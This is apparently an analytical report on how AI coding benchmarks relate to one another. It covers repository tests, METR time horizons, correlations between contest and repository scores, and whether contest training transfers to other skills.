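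ExpertCrowd-SWE, from November 2026, tests whether agents can work from short instructions. Practising engineers wrote the requests, which have a median length of 148 words. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which is not a significant difference, and Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46.5%. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its attempts.

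Real-SWE uses private code that companies have licensed to the testers, which largely rules out memorised solutions. Its tasks include billing, tax calculations and moving customers to a new system. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports the best score, 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1, with GPT-6 Astra second. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 17 points. The reversal may be chance, because Real-SWE has only ten tasks, but it shows that one repository-level test cannot represent all the others.

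The longest tests require an agent to write a whole program. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, the agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the user's instructions, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small utilities to FFmpeg, a large video-processing tool. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, agents have up to six hours and a thousand steps, without internet access, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. The four leading agents in the original study spent 23% to 34% of their actions trying out the program to see what it did. Epoch AI's MirrorCode, presented in O'Connell's *MirrorCode* (2026), also requires AI to rebuild entire programs without seeing their source code.

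These tests measure whether an agent can keep a large piece of work consistent over many hours, which contests do not. In other respects they are closer to a contest than the Django fix is. The agent starts with an empty folder, so it has no existing code to fit in with. It knows that the program can be written because it has a working copy, and it can settle most questions about correct behaviour by running that copy.

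### Time horizons

METR has another way to measure performance on long tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task has to be before a model succeeds only half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the model's 50% time horizon. The estimate comes from a fitted curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

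where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If k were 1, a model with a horizon of 24 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 6 hours. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

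The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

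METR describes its standard tasks as self-contained, well specified and "cleaner" than real work, and compares a model's time horizon to what a new employee or outside contractor could do. Someone who knows the project would often need much less time for the same task. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not mean that a model can replace an engineer for that long.

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

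Data from inside AI companies also suggest shorter horizons for everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate. The horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the longer horizons from the models' scores on other tests, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But an error in those estimates seems unlikely to be large enough to explain the whole difference, and messier work plausibly explains much of it.

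### When a repository test becomes a contest again

To make a fair test out of a bug report, its builders have to restore much of what makes a contest problem easy to grade:

| Feature of contest problems | How SWE-bench restores it | What engineers often face |
|---|---|---|
| A solution exists | It uses only faults that someone has fixed | A report may be mistaken, or the fix may not be worth making |
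| The statement is complete | Reviewers removed unclear reports | A vague request, and a colleague to question about it |
| A decisive check exists | It uses only fixes that came with tests | They write the tests, and colleagues judge the result |
| The work is short | Most accepted fixes with tests are small | Projects that last for months |

Cognition quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that starts from a real library but reads much like a contest problem. The task is to write a faster version of the library, which compares networks. The instructions specify which features to leave out, how large the test networks are, and that the new version must be at least 5,000 times as fast.

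This is hard to avoid without making the test unfair. OpenAI counts missing requirements as defects, while Cognition deliberately leaves requirements out because noticing them is part of an engineer's job. The two positions are compatible if the missing requirements can be found in the codebase. A developer can discover that a neighbouring function has the same fault, but nobody can work out that the tests expect the name `get_annotation`. Telling these cases apart takes expert effort, which is one reason FrontierCode's tasks took more than 40 hours each to build.

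Even the newer tests guarantee that a solution exists, as contests do. A model's contest score may therefore correlate more strongly with its repository score than with its value as an engineer. Suppose that two unrelated skills matter, solving clear problems and handling unclear ones, and that a contest measures only the first. Contest scores might then have a correlation of 0.9 with a repository test that mostly measures the first skill, but only 0.6 with real engineering performance, which might depend more on the second.

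In this example, the repository test would still have a correlation of 0.89 with real engineering (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.44 × 0.8, where 0.44 and 0.8 are the weights of the second skill). Contests would not predict real work nearly as well, even though they predict the repository test, because the repository test's correlation with contests comes mainly from the first skill, while its correlation with real work comes partly from the second.

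## How closely do contest scores track repository scores across models?

Models that score higher on contest problems usually score higher on repository-level tasks too, when the comparison includes models from several years. In Epoch AI's data, the typical rank correlation between tests of different kinds is about 0.7. The link may be much weaker among models released around the same time. One model with gold-level results in three major contests ranked third of four models on repository work. Few researchers have published a direct correlation between contest and repository scores, so most of the evidence comes from studies of many tests at once.

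### Reading a rank correlation

Spearman's rho compares the order in which two tests place the same models. To calculate it, rank the models from best to worst on each test and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. With n models and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Rho is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests, since every d is then 0, and −1 if one order is the exact reverse of the other. Using ranks instead of scores makes sense for AI tests because scores bunch up near the maximum, where gaining five points may take as much progress as gaining thirty lower down.

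Correlations are easier to interpret as odds. Suppose that scores on two tests follow bell curves and have an ordinary correlation of r. If someone picks two models at random, the one that does better on the first test also does better on the second with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

That gives 50% for a correlation of 0, 67% for 0.5, 80% for 0.8 and 90% for 0.95. For data like these, rho is nearly the same as r, so the probabilities apply to rank correlations too.

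### Epoch AI's matrix and its components

Epoch AI calculated rho for every pair of 17 benchmarks, chosen so that each pair had at least five models in common. The median is 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median is 0.68 for pairs from different categories and 0.79 for pairs from the same one. (The analysis notes on the same page swap these two figures and mention 15 benchmarks, but the order given here fits Epoch AI's own summary.)

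A mathematics contest and a repository test belong to different categories, so the more relevant figure for them is the cross-category median correlation of 0.68. At that correlation, the model that scores higher on one test would also score higher on the other about 75% of the time. A programming contest and a repository test would both count as coding. The median for pairs in the same category is 0.79, but the correlation for any particular pair can differ substantially from it. The benchmarks' correlations with Epoch AI's overall index of ability range from 0.46 to 0.96, even though each benchmark contributes to the index.

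Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, including 0.28 for practice papers for the AIME contest and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. Models that score high on this component therefore tend to do well on both.

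The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. It gives positive weights to tests in which an agent operates a computer or runs a simulated factory, and negative weights to visual tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. Several Claude models score highest on it and GPT-5 scores lowest, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. This is some evidence that a model can be relatively strong at agentic work and relatively weak at advanced mathematics, or the reverse. But neither the practice AIME nor SWE-bench Verified is among the tests with the largest weights on this component, so it provides little evidence about those two.

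Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from those of the five most similar models. This may make the data look more orderly than they are, because the estimates can't show when a model is unusually bad at something.

A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. SWE-bench Pro helps define an ability for agentic tasks, and FrontierMath helps define one for scientific knowledge and reasoning. The four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did. However, only 6% of model-test combinations had scores, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities.

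A rough clustering of Epoch AI's scores also put SWE-bench Verified and the practice AIME in different groups. SWE-bench Verified was in the group with command-line tasks and office work, and the practice AIME was in the group with science questions. But the first group also included chess puzzles, and the second included a geography game, so some of the grouping may be noise.

### Other studies of the general factor

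A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, looked for one in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one that explains 75% of the variation. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Three of the loadings matter here:

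| Test | What it contains | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Problems from programming contest sites | 0.926 |
| AIME 2025 | A mathematics contest | 0.870 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks that an agent carries out in a command line | 0.834 |

If two tests shared only this factor, their correlation would be the product of their loadings. That gives 0.926 × 0.834 = 0.77 for LiveCodeBench and Terminal-Bench, and 0.870 × 0.834 = 0.73 for AIME and Terminal-Bench. These are estimates from the factor model, not measured correlations, and Terminal-Bench covers more than repository work, but they are close to Epoch AI's medians. The factor leaves about 30% of the variation in Terminal-Bench scores unexplained (1 − 0.834²), which may reflect skills specific to agents as well as noise.

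The largest collection of scores comes from *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026). Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, enough to fill 23% of a table with a cell for each model on each benchmark. In the parts of the table without gaps, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. They say that SWE-bench Verified scores correlate strongly with scores on AIME and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

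They then built a method that predicts a model's missing scores from its known ones, with a median error of 4.6 points on hidden scores. They also searched for the five benchmarks that together best predict all the others. The search found Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates its participants, along with two tests of broad knowledge, a set of difficult science questions and a set of visual puzzles. Contest ratings therefore seem to be informative about other abilities, but the result does not show how well they alone would predict repository scores.

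The percentages in these studies are not comparable because the tests, the models and the treatment of gaps all differ. The studies all find a strong general factor that includes both contests and agentic tasks.

### Direct comparisons are rare

Many developers publish both contest and repository scores, but seldom for the same test versions under the same conditions. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) compares six agents on several tests, including LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified. It uses SWE-bench Verified as its main point of comparison, partly because all six agents had official scores on it.

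Fewer new models may have both contest and repository scores that can be compared. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) collected nine coding benchmarks from the reports on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. They include DeepSWE, with 113 tasks from 91 repositories, and SWE-Atlas, which also tests whether an agent can answer questions about a codebase. *MathArena* no longer runs its contest tests on new models, and OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified. A correlation between the two best-known kinds of test would therefore mostly describe older models.

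*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) comes close to a direct comparison. It examines ten base models, which have finished their initial training on text but not the later training that turns them into assistants or agents. The paper compares each base model's scores on short coding tests with the SWE-bench Verified score of the finished model.

| Short test of the base model | What the model has to do | Rho with later SWE-bench Verified score |
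|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write one short function from a description | −0.39 |
| MBPP | Write one short function from a description | 0.09 |
| RepoBench | Complete code using other files in the project | 0.83 |

With ten models, a correlation has to be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The results for HumanEval and MBPP are therefore consistent with there being no relationship, and the negative correlation is not evidence that skill at short problems lowers repository scores. Both tests are also much easier than contests, so harder self-contained problems might have predicted repository scores better.

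Yu and colleagues then built an evaluation from strong agents' successful attempts at repository-level tasks. They replayed each attempt to find the first edit after which all the tests passed, then measured the probability each base model assigned to that edit, given everything the agent had done before it. With attempts from DeepSWE, the rank correlation with the models' later SWE-bench Verified scores was 0.96. This and the RepoBench result suggest that the setting of the problem matters, because base models that handled code well in the context of a project went on to do well on SWE-bench, while skill at isolated functions made little difference.

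### A contest winner that came third of four

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 is a small model whose weights anyone can download. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that the model reached gold level on the problems from three 2025 contests. It scored 35 out of 42 on the IMO and 439.28 out of 600 on the IOI, about one point above the IOI gold threshold, and solved 10 of the 12 ICPC World Finals problems.

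The paper compares it with three other models released within a few months of each other. The last column below gives the correlation (rho) between scores on each test and on SWE-bench Verified, calculated from the paper's data.

| Test | Nemotron-3-Nano | Nemotron-3-Super | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Rho with SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 74.6 | 87.2 | 0.2 |
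| LiveCodeBench Pro, medium problems | 3.5 | 23.2 | 17.8 | 27.6 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 73.0 | 79.2 | 84.2 | 76.1 | 1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.5 | 31.0 | 40.5 | 21.1 | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8 | 60.5 | 69.2 | 50.2 | – |

On LiveCodeBench, the order from best to worst is Cascade 2, Super, Qwen3.5, Nano. On SWE-bench Verified it is Qwen3.5, Super, Cascade 2, Nano. Cascade 2 and Qwen3.5 each differ by two ranks, and the other two models don't move. The sum of d² is therefore 4 + 4 = 8, and

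rho = 1 − (6 × 8) / (4 × 15) = 0.2.

Cascade 2 scored higher than Qwen3.5 on all three contest-style tests in the table but 19 points lower on repository work. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it trails Qwen3.5 on agentic tasks and on tests that require a lot of knowledge. They say future models will need stronger initial training in knowledge and more reinforcement learning on agentic tasks.

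Four models are far too few to estimate a correlation. They can appear in 24 orders, 11 of which would give a rho of at least 0.2, so the result could easily arise by chance even if the two abilities were unrelated. It also depends heavily on the choice of models. Removing Nano would change rho to −1, while removing any one of the other three would change it to 0.5.

The comparison still shows that gold-level contest results don't guarantee first place on repository work among similar models, since Cascade 2 came third. Release dates can't explain the disagreement between contest and repository rankings, because the models are about the same age.

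Contests may miss differences in knowledge that affect repository scores. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and two other knowledge tests in the paper rank the four models in the same order as SWE-bench Verified. Any specific order of four models has a 1 in 24 chance of coming up at random, but the three knowledge tests resemble one another, so they aren't independent confirmations. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' explanation that Cascade 2 lacks knowledge that Qwen3.5 has.

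Developers tested their own models, perhaps under different conditions, so the scores may not be fully comparable. Yang and colleagues label all four SWE-bench scores as results with OpenHands, a common agent scaffold, but three are official figures they did not remeasure. The experiment by Yu and colleagues partly addresses this problem. They gave the base versions of Nano, Super and Qwen3.5 identical further training and tested them in one set-up. The models scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% respectively, the same ranking as in the official results. Differences in testing therefore don't seem to explain why Qwen3.5 beats Super on SWE-bench Verified despite its lower LiveCodeBench score. The experiment did not include Cascade 2.

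Cascade 2 and Nano share a developer and a base model. The later training that produced Cascade 2 led to scores 19 points higher than Nano's on LiveCodeBench and 11 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. So even in the clearest counterexample, contest and repository scores both rose, although the training included software tasks as well as contest problems.

### Why mixing old and new models raises the correlation

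Newer models beat older ones on almost every test. A study that includes several generations will therefore find a positive correlation between most pairs of tests, even if each model's rank within its generation differs from one test to the other.

Suppose there are three models from 2024 and three from 2026. All the 2026 models beat all the 2024 models on both tests, but within each year the repository test exactly reverses the contest order, so the rank correlation (rho) is −1. Across all six models rho is 0.54, and with five such generations it would be 0.93. Choosing the model with the higher contest score would still be wrong whenever both candidates came from the same generation, even though a rho of 0.93 makes the contest look like an excellent guide to repository work.

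Partial correlation estimates how closely two tests would agree among models with the same release date. Let r be the correlation between the tests, and let a and b be their correlations with release date. The partial correlation is

(r − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If two tests correlate 0.80 with each other and 0.85 each with release date, the partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.7225) / 0.2775, or 0.28. In terms of the odds above, the better model on one test would be better on the other about 80% of the time among models of all ages, but only about 59% of the time among models of the same age. Small changes in the starting figures have large effects:

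| Correlation between the tests | Correlation of each test with release date | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.08 |

Contest and repository scores can have a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 when models of different ages are pooled, whether the scores are strongly related or unrelated among models of the same age.

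Krakauer (2026) made this kind of adjustment in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using real scores from 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, short programming problems and science. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the test, which corresponds to correlations of 0.69 to 0.85. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and compared how far the models were above or below it.

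Scores on the five tests still correlated well after the adjustment, at 0.71 on average, though the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Krakauer gives the average correlation before the adjustment as 0.82, but a 90% share implies about 0.87 for five tests. Because the adjusted correlation stayed high, the example with a partial correlation of 0.28 may be too pessimistic. However, none of the five tests involves repository work, because too few of the models had SWE-bench Verified scores.

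Krakauer also looked at each period separately, using four of the tests:

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 |

The last group includes the first reasoning models, and the decline could mean that models were becoming more specialised. But the group contains only four models, and scores on several of the tests were close to the maximum by then, which also weakens correlations. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

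Model size, like release date, can raise scores on every test, so mixing small and large models can raise a correlation just as mixing old and new ones can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores partly reflects model size. When Kearns built a statistical model that accounts for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. The remaining abilities predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than an existing method based on size and general ability did.

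These adjustments can also remove too much. If newer and larger models score higher because they have greater general ability, adjusting for date or size also removes some of the effect of that ability. The pooled correlation is appropriate for comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026, whatever made the scores rise together, while the partial correlation is more relevant to choosing between two models released last month.

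### Few models, full marks and different agents

Even a carefully adjusted correlation can be misleading if it rests on a handful of models. In *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own test of reasoning about data structures with two coding benchmarks. Scores on their test had a rank correlation of 0.97 with LiveCodeBench across five models and 0.90 with SWE-bench across six. These two small, different sets of models can't show that LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench agree closely with each other, although correlations this high across the same large group would imply it.

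Epoch AI's minimum of five shared models is also low. With five models and no ties, only identical or exactly reversed rankings are statistically significant at the 5% level. A median over many pairs is more reliable than any single entry in the matrix, but the pairs often share models, so they are not independent. Epoch AI warns that its correlations rest on few observations and that tests whose models span many years tend to show higher correlations. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, while another benchmark in the collection covers only models released since December 2024.

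Correlations become harder to measure as scores approach the maximum. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the best scores on SWE-bench and its Verified version rose from 1.96% to 95.0% in about thirty months. OpenAI found flaws in Verified, so the order of models near the top may partly reflect how much each had memorised. The review's recent scores also come mostly from Anthropic's models, because other companies rarely publish a Verified score on release day.

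Measurement noise causes a related problem. Call a test's reliability the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. The correlation that researchers observe is then roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B).

Suppose that the leading models' real abilities vary by about as much as their scores change from run to run. Each test then has a reliability of 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. Range restriction is a separate effect that also weakens correlations among the best models. A weak correlation among these models may therefore mean only that the tests cannot distinguish them, not that contest and repository skills have diverged.

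Agent set-ups add more noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and that different testing software can change it by more than 5. Developers also adapt the set-up to their own models. In *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai reports testing GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands and a tailored instruction prompt. It got consistent results with two agent frameworks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the choice of framework doesn't always matter much.

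Random differences in set-up weaken a correlation, but systematic ones can strengthen it. A developer with a large budget may spend more on both its contest entries and its coding agents, which would raise both scores even if the two skills were unrelated.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) separately estimates how much the model and the agent software contribute to scores on several agentic coding benchmarks. Its ranking of models looks plausible, with well-regarded models at the top. Its estimates for the software are less convincing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gets a surprisingly low value, but it appears on only one of the benchmarks. Reliably separating the model's contribution from the software's requires testing many models with the same software, and each model with several kinds of software.

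Finally, a model's scores can differ between repository tests. In the data from Yu and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4 26B scored 52.0% on the Python-only SWE-bench Verified but 17.3% on a version that covers nine programming languages. A contest score cannot track both results equally well, so its correlation with repository work depends on which test is used to measure that work.

### Predictions across years and among rivals

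Across models released over several years, a contest score is a good guide to roughly how well a model will do on repository-level tasks. A model that solves hard contest problems probably belongs to a recent generation, and recent generations are far better at repository work. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how accurately they could predict a new model's unknown scores from known ones. For each of 27 models, they used only data from before its release and five of its own scores. The median error was 4.8 points, which is small compared with a rise of more than 90 points on SWE-bench in thirty months.

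The same error is large when comparing current rivals. On SWE-bench Verified, 4.8 points correspond to 24 of the 500 items, while neighbouring entries on the leaderboard usually differ by one item. The method's predictions preserved 92% of the rankings between pairs of models, but only with a five-point margin for the true scores. That margin allows for errors in ranking closely matched models, where a buyer would most want a prediction.

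Those predictions also draw on several kinds of test. Nobody has measured how well a contest score alone predicts repository performance among models released in the same few months. The estimates from older models and other tests suggest a positive relationship, but it could be anywhere from weak to fairly strong. A small difference in contest scores is therefore little evidence of which of two recent models will work better on a codebase.

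A large difference between models' contest scores deserves more weight if their other scores differ in the same direction. Nemotron-Cascade 2 beat its rivals on contest problems but came third on science questions and command-line tasks, and also on repository work. This is only one example, but a contest score much better than a model's other results is probably a poor predictor of its repository performance.

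## Which skills carry over when a model is trained on contest problems?

Training on contest problems makes a model better at other contests, and training on mathematics often helps with short programming problems too. Contest training seems to do little for repository-level work. NVIDIA tested three small models before and after training on contest programming, and the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by at most one percentage point. None of the experiments described here tested research-level mathematics.

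To find out whether contest skill helps with other work, researchers can train a model on one kind of task and test it on another. Transfer is any resulting improvement on the second task. Correlations cannot answer this question, because developers may train models for both contests and other work.

### Two explanations for scores that rise together

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In a "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does at every task, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together there, because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

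Training an AI system on one task sometimes teaches it only that task and sometimes gives it broader skills. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of text from the web, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Suppose that across many models, a gain of 10 points on contests usually comes with a gain of 8 points on repository-level tasks. If a developer then trains a model only for contests and its contest score rises by 10 points, its repository score should rise by about 8 points in a deep world and not at all in a contingent one. A gain in between would mean that the two kinds of task share some skills but not others.

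Epoch AI considers the "Claudiness" component of benchmark scores slight evidence for the contingent view. Developers also invest heavily in specialised training data, which would be less necessary if the deep view were right. But they might buy such data even if transfer were excellent, so their spending does not settle the question.

A model trained on contest problems can gain points on an unrelated test just by learning something trivial, such as putting its answer where the grading program looks for it. Several of the results below include such gains.

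### How models learn from checkable answers

Contest problems suit reinforcement learning because a program can check each solution and reward it, usually with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and training makes each one more or less likely according to

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

where the average and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right solutions therefore get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

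The model learns nothing from a problem if its eight attempts are all right or all wrong. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calculates that this happens 43% of the time when the model has a 10% chance of solving the problem on each attempt, and 66% of the time when the chance is 5%. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve sometimes.

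The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. This can teach it methods it would rarely have found alone, but it also learns to imitate the stronger model's wording.

### From mathematics to programming, but not to law

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 programming problems and one on 40,000 questions from other subjects. They then gave each copy 16 tests, including the AIME, programming contest problems, and questions about law, finance and medicine.

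The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and programming but got worse at other subjects. Its scores rose 3.1 points on mathematics and fell 1.8 points on everything else combined. The copy trained on programming also got worse at other subjects, and its gains carried over to mathematics less reliably.

Mathematics practice affected another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, somewhat differently, raising its scores by 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 points on other tests. In both experiments, the gain on mathematics was about five points larger than the change on other tests. For the first model, this gap grew during training and levelled off after about one pass through the problems.

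Hu and colleagues think that skills transfer between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by exact logical steps, while legal questions require interpretation and wide knowledge. But the copy trained on other subjects got better at mathematics and worse at the kind of question it had practiced. Hu and colleagues suggest that less structured reasoning includes structured reasoning. Alternatively, practice of any sort may teach a small model to finish its answer and present it properly.

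They also compared 18 existing models with the versions those models were trained from. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had practised and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. However, two versions of one model gained 30 and 25 points in their own subject, and without them the average change in practised subjects would have been slightly negative. The controlled experiment is better evidence, though none of its 16 tests involved repository-level tasks.

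### Why the training method matters

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two training methods on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and another by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions, after removing those with wrong answers.

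| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (recognising made-up information) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

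The two versions scored almost the same on the AIME. The one trained by reinforcement learning also gained 11 points on contest programming without being trained on it, while the fine-tuned one lost 8. The fine-tuned version also became much worse at following instructions. More than 20 models from other developers showed a similar pattern, although those models differed in many other ways.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to supervised fine-tuning changing the model more than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning only adjusts how likely the model is to write things it already writes, whereas fine-tuning trains it to match another model's text word by word. When they compared word probabilities before and after training, they found that reinforcement learning had mainly affected connecting words such as "But" and "So", while fine-tuning had also affected many words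 unrelated to the problem.

Measurements of the models' internal activity only partly support this explanation. On mathematics, the average shift in activity was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after fine-tuning. On conversation and instruction tests, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the fine-tuned model did far worse. The size of the shift therefore cannot fully explain the damage.

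The paper's transfer index is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain on mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the index is 80% on other reasoning tests, but nearly all of that comes from the planning test, where the score rose to six times its starting value. Without that test, the index would be about 15%.

The planning gain is also weak evidence of transfer. A third version, fine-tuned on shorter solutions, reached 69% on the planning test even though its average mathematics score had risen by less than five points. The starting model probably could not answer in the expected form, and any of the three kinds of training could have taught it to. The 11-point gain on LiveCodeBench is more convincing, because the fine-tuned versions did not show a similar gain.

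### What 22,000 contest problems taught a small model

NVIDIA's contest pipeline, which led to its record score at IOI 2026, shows how much contest training can improve a model's contest performance. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems from 16 families of competitions and from online platforms. They fine-tuned a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano, three times on 1.2 million worked solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,847 of the problems.

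| Stage | IOI 2025 (out of 600) | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 130 | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 280 | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | 51.0% | 71.6% |

These scores are averages for a single attempt per problem. The researchers kept the test problems out of the training data, so the model had not simply memorised their solutions.

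The model also learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Before training, its best results from 200 attempts at each problem totaled 272 points. After training, it averaged more than that with one attempt per problem. Most of this improvement came from training on the stronger model's solutions. When the researchers skipped that stage and used reinforcement learning alone, the score rose only from 130 to about 149 in 30 steps.

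A much larger NVIDIA model started at 273 points on the IOI and gained only about 31 from training on such solutions. It had less contest training than the small model, but its higher starting score probably also limited its gain. Large gains in small models may therefore be a poor guide to how much the leading models would improve.

All three tests are programming contests, so they measure transfer between contests. Ficek and colleagues reported no repository-level or research-level test, and they warn that their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming. The model's score on repository-level tasks could have risen, stayed the same or fallen. A fall is possible because most of the training was supervised fine-tuning, which damaged other skills in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

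### From contest programming to repositories

An earlier NVIDIA paper, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), comes closest to measuring how contest practice affects repository work. It describes the predecessors of Nemotron-Cascade 2, two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. The researchers trained each model in a series of reinforcement learning stages, each on a different kind of task, and tested it after every stage. The table gives the range of changes across the three models, in percentage points.

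| Training stage, in order | LiveCodeBench v6 | AIME 2025 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, without mathematics or contest problems | +9.2 to +10.6 | +0.7 to +3.5 | +2.1 to +4.3 |
| Mathematics problems | −0.3 to +2.2 | +1.0 to +7.9 | +0.1 to +2.3 |
| Contest programming problems | +2.4 to +4.1 | −1.4 to +1.6 | −0.1 to +1.0 |
| Repairs to real repositories | −0.4 to +0.4 | −0.4 to −0.2 | +3.5 to +5.6 |

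(The table leaves out a stage on following instructions, which changed these scores by less than three points.)

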